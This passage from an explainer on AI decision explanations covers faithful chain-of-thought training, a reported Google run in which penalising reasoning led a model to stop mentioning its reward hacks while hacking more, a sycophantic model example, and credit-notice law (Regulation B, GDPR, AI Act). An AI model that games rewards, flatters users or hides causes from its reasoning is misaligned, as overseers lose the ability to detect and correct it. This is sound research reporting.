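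The comparison isn't exact. The people read explanations only from GPT-4, while the language models' figures also cover GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. And with 28 volunteers, the study can't measure a small effect precisely. Still, the difference is large, and on the questions that both had judged, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Results from model predictors, including Mayne and colleagues' NSG scores, may therefore be weak evidence of how much an explanation helps a person.

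Participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered, and sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. This supports telling Ana the bank's rule, which she can apply to any new request.

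### Training models to cite the real cause

Models can learn to mention hints that influence them. Hase and Potts developed *counterfactual simulation training*, which rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. For hints, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and again without it.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning written with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
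3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to say outright that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes reasoning that passed more likely and reasoning that failed less likely, and the cycle repeats.

The method rewards the model for mentioning a hint that changed its answer and for not attributing its answer to a hint that had no effect. It doesn't discourage the model from following hints.

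Accuracy would be a poor measure of how well a reader detects a hint's influence. If hints change 35% of answers, a reader who always says "the hint made no difference" is right 65% of the time while catching none of the influenced answers. Hase and Potts use the *G-mean*, which multiplies the share of influenced answers that the reader catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly clears, then takes the square root of the product. A reader who never suspects a hint gets a G-mean of zero because the first share is zero.

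On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Asking for faithful reasoning helped far less. Hase and Potts gave another model, Qwen3-235B, several such instructions, including a description of the test itself, and training beat the best of them by 25 points.

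One example concerned a woman who ate a doughnut that her husband had been saving. The user had added that she thought it was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally call it unacceptable, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Its explanation had become more faithful, but it was just as sycophantic and still gave the answer the user wanted.

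The training didn't make the reasoning longer, which averaged 137 words before and 133 after. When Hase and Potts instead used reinforcement learning alone, rewarding good reasoning without any rewriting, the average rose to 187 words, and the model took about five times as long to reach the same score. A faithful explanation may need to cite different causes, but not necessarily more of them.

The model may not have learned to report its causes in general. It did well on new sets of questions and on kinds of hint that it hadn't seen in training, but training barely helped with hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, but from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts trained separately for broader changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance, and saw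 no transfer between hints and these changes. Simulators' accuracy on the broader changes rose by only about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions this came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning.

The model may therefore have learned the narrower skill of recognising a persuasive remark in the question and judging whether it would have answered differently without it. That would still help someone checking for flattery, but it would be less useful to Ana, whose application contains no planted hint, only two ordinary facts that the model has to weigh correctly.

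### When training teaches a model not to mention a cause

Training can also push explanations the other way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety and security for a new model. Google also estimated what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, by analysing a run in which the model sometimes used *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

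Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Over the course of the run:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common;
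- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the 61% figure is based on words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them, for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 would have gone unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126, so openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones quadrupled.

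Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A model penalised for reasoning that mentions a hack can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and leaving it out doesn't lower its task score.

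Hase and Potts also train on written reasoning, but they reward the model for mentioning a cause whether or not the cause was good. Combining the two approaches could undo the benefit. If a company trained a model to say when it was flattering a user, then penalised every answer that said so, the model's easiest way to score better would be to stop admitting the flattery while still flattering. To discourage a behaviour without teaching the model to hide it, developers need to detect it in what the model does, for example by asking the question again without the user's opinion and checking whether the answer changes.

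Some models may be better able than others to leave causes out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control its own chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't yet exist. When a model scores high, a cause's absence from its reasoning is weaker evidence that the cause played no part, though the score doesn't show that the model conceals anything.

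## What do laws on automated decisions require?

The law may limit how Ana's bank can explain its decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, usually as a short list of factors. In the European Union, people can ask how a company's software reached a decision about them. Neither system guarantees that Ana will learn what to change.

### Principal reasons in the United States

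Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no evidence for choosing four.

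The commentary is stricter about which causes a lender cites than about how it describes them:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A bank couldn't blame Ana's irregular income if its model ignored income.
- The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as the age of her car.
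- If a fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as an earlier bankruptcy, the lender must name it.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

A lender that refuses a loan because a credit report shows overdue debts must cite the debts, not just the report.

### Picking reasons from a score

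Many lenders add up points for each factor and refuse anyone whose total is too low. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons for a refusal from such a score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

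To try this on Ana, we can turn Rule A into a scorecard. The bank gives one point for a clean payment record and one for asking for a small loan, and approves anyone with at least one point. Of every 1,000 applicants, 420 have exactly one point, 360 for a clean record and 60 for a small loan. Those 420 applicants therefore average 0.86 points for the record and 0.14 for the loan. Ana has no points for either, so she falls short by these amounts.

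Now suppose the bank gives two points for a small loan instead of one. Every decision stays the same, but the reasons change:

| Points for a small loan | Ana compared with | Shortfall on payment record | Shortfall on loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicants who only just passed | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1 | All applicants | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Applicants who only just passed | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | All applicants | 0.90 | 1.20 |

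With the second scorecard, the two approved methods give different main reasons. Under the first method, the size of the loan isn't a reason at all, although Ana would have got a smaller loan. The bank could argue that a notice citing only the missed payment was lawful. The problem, as with Shapley values, is that whoever picks the comparison group also picks the foil. Here, everyone who only just passed had asked for a large loan, so comparing Ana with them can't show that the amount mattered.

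### What the notice would tell Ana

Suppose the bank instead lists both facts, "Delinquent payment" and "Amount of loan requested." The list would be accurate under either rule, and the commentary doesn't require the bank to explain how the two facts combine. Ana therefore can't tell which rule the bank uses, or whether asking for a smaller loan would help.

The bank could solve this problem under Rule A by offering her a smaller loan in the same letter. The commentary allows a lender to combine a refusal with a counteroffer but doesn't require one.

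A notice can also be too short because the law requires it to be accurate. If the bank's program applies Rule B by checking payment records first, it never checks the size of Ana's loan, so the bank must leave the size out of its reasons. Ana might wait until the missed payment no longer counts, apply for the same amount and be refused again because of the loan's size.

The CFPB had given lenders further guidance on these notices in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the proper use of sample forms, and described the notices as a way to prevent discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

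Withdrawing guidance does not amend the regulation, and the commentary makes no exception for complex models, so a lender that couldn't identify the real reasons for its model's refusals would still seem to be in breach. A list of two factors would only partly serve the purpose the bureau gives for notices. It would prompt Ana to check her credit record for mistakes, but it wouldn't show her whether to ask for less.

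### An explanation of the logic in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

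A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a second court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose:

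- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice instead compared the language versions of the GDPR. It found that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish, while the English and German words also suggest that people can understand the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

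Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can understand an automated decision well enough to use their rights to contest it and give their own view of it. A company must explain the decision even if its calculations are complicated, and the explanation must at least show people which of their data the company used.

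The court also suggested one way to meet the standard, but did not require companies to use it. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

For Ana, such an explanation could do what the American notice doesn't:

| Rule | American notice listing both factors | European explanation showing every change that matters |
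|---|---|---|
| A | Delinquent payment; amount requested | Either a clean record or a smaller loan would have brought approval |
| B | Delinquent payment; amount requested | Only a clean record and a smaller loan together would have brought approval |

But the judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must describe. The bank could write, "We used your payment record and the amount you requested. With a clean record and a smaller loan, you would have been approved." This explanation identifies the data, describes a change that would have altered the result, and is true under both rules. Yet under Rule A, it would wrongly suggest that Ana must wait for a clean record. Barocas and colleagues' warning about the power of whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore applies to legal explanations too.

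A national court might reject that letter as too vague about the principles the bank applied. But the right exists mainly to help people contest decisions. If the missed payment is another lender's mistake, an explanation that identifies the payment gives Ana what she needs to contest the decision. If the record is correct and the bank applied its rule properly, she may have nothing to contest, and she needs advice on what to ask for next.

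### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

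In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers, among others, systems that assess people's creditworthiness. They argue that it goes further than the GDPR because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision, provided the system's output can substantially influence that decision. For example, if a loan officer reviews Ana's application properly but gives great weight to the model's recommendation, Article 86 could apply even if the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not.

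The difference narrowed in 2023, when the Court of Justice extended those GDPR rules to credit scores that play a decisive part in another company's decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR right does. So if the model refuses Ana by itself, she would use the GDPR.

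In the loan officer's case, the bank would have to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. Under either rule, those elements would presumably be the missed payment and the large loan. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to explain how those elements combine or what change would have led to approval. BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both laws call for meaningful explanations, and it wants official guidelines to confirm this.

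Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual by Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025). The European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that as the AI Act's general starting date and didn't postpone Article 86 by name. But it delayed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, therefore treats August 2026 as the start of the remaining provisions, not of the full high-risk regime.

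Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have no practical effect before December 2027. The amended transitional rules support this reading. For high-risk systems already on the market by then, the AI Act will generally apply to the companies that supply or use them only if the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts every lending model now in use, and Ana's bank could remain exempt after 2027 by not changing its model's design significantly. The amending law doesn't expressly settle what happens to Article 86 in the meantime, so Ana would have a stronger case under the GDPR.

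### Trade secrets

A company may have a commercial reason to give less detail. A scoring formula can be valuable because competitors don't have it, and EU law protects such information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The GDPR provides that access to personal data should not harm trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets when it refused to tell CK more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would endanger a company's secrets.

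The Court of Justice accepted that secrecy can limit an explanation but rejected it as a reason to withhold everything. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exclusion was incompatible with this case-by-case assessment.

CK's case shows why someone independent needs to examine the calculation. According to the Austrian court, the information she received indicated very good credit standing, although she had actually been assessed as unable to afford 10 euros a month. She couldn't resolve that contradiction without seeing the real calculation. An authority with access to it could, without revealing the formula to a competitor.

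The court's standard also makes the conflict less common, since a good explanation rarely needs to include the formula. Telling one applicant which changes would have mattered reveals very little about a complicated model. Rule A is so short that explaining it reveals it in full, but Ana could already work it out from four test applications. If the bank wanted to keep its 10,000-euro limit confidential, it could tell her that it would have approved 9,000 euros.
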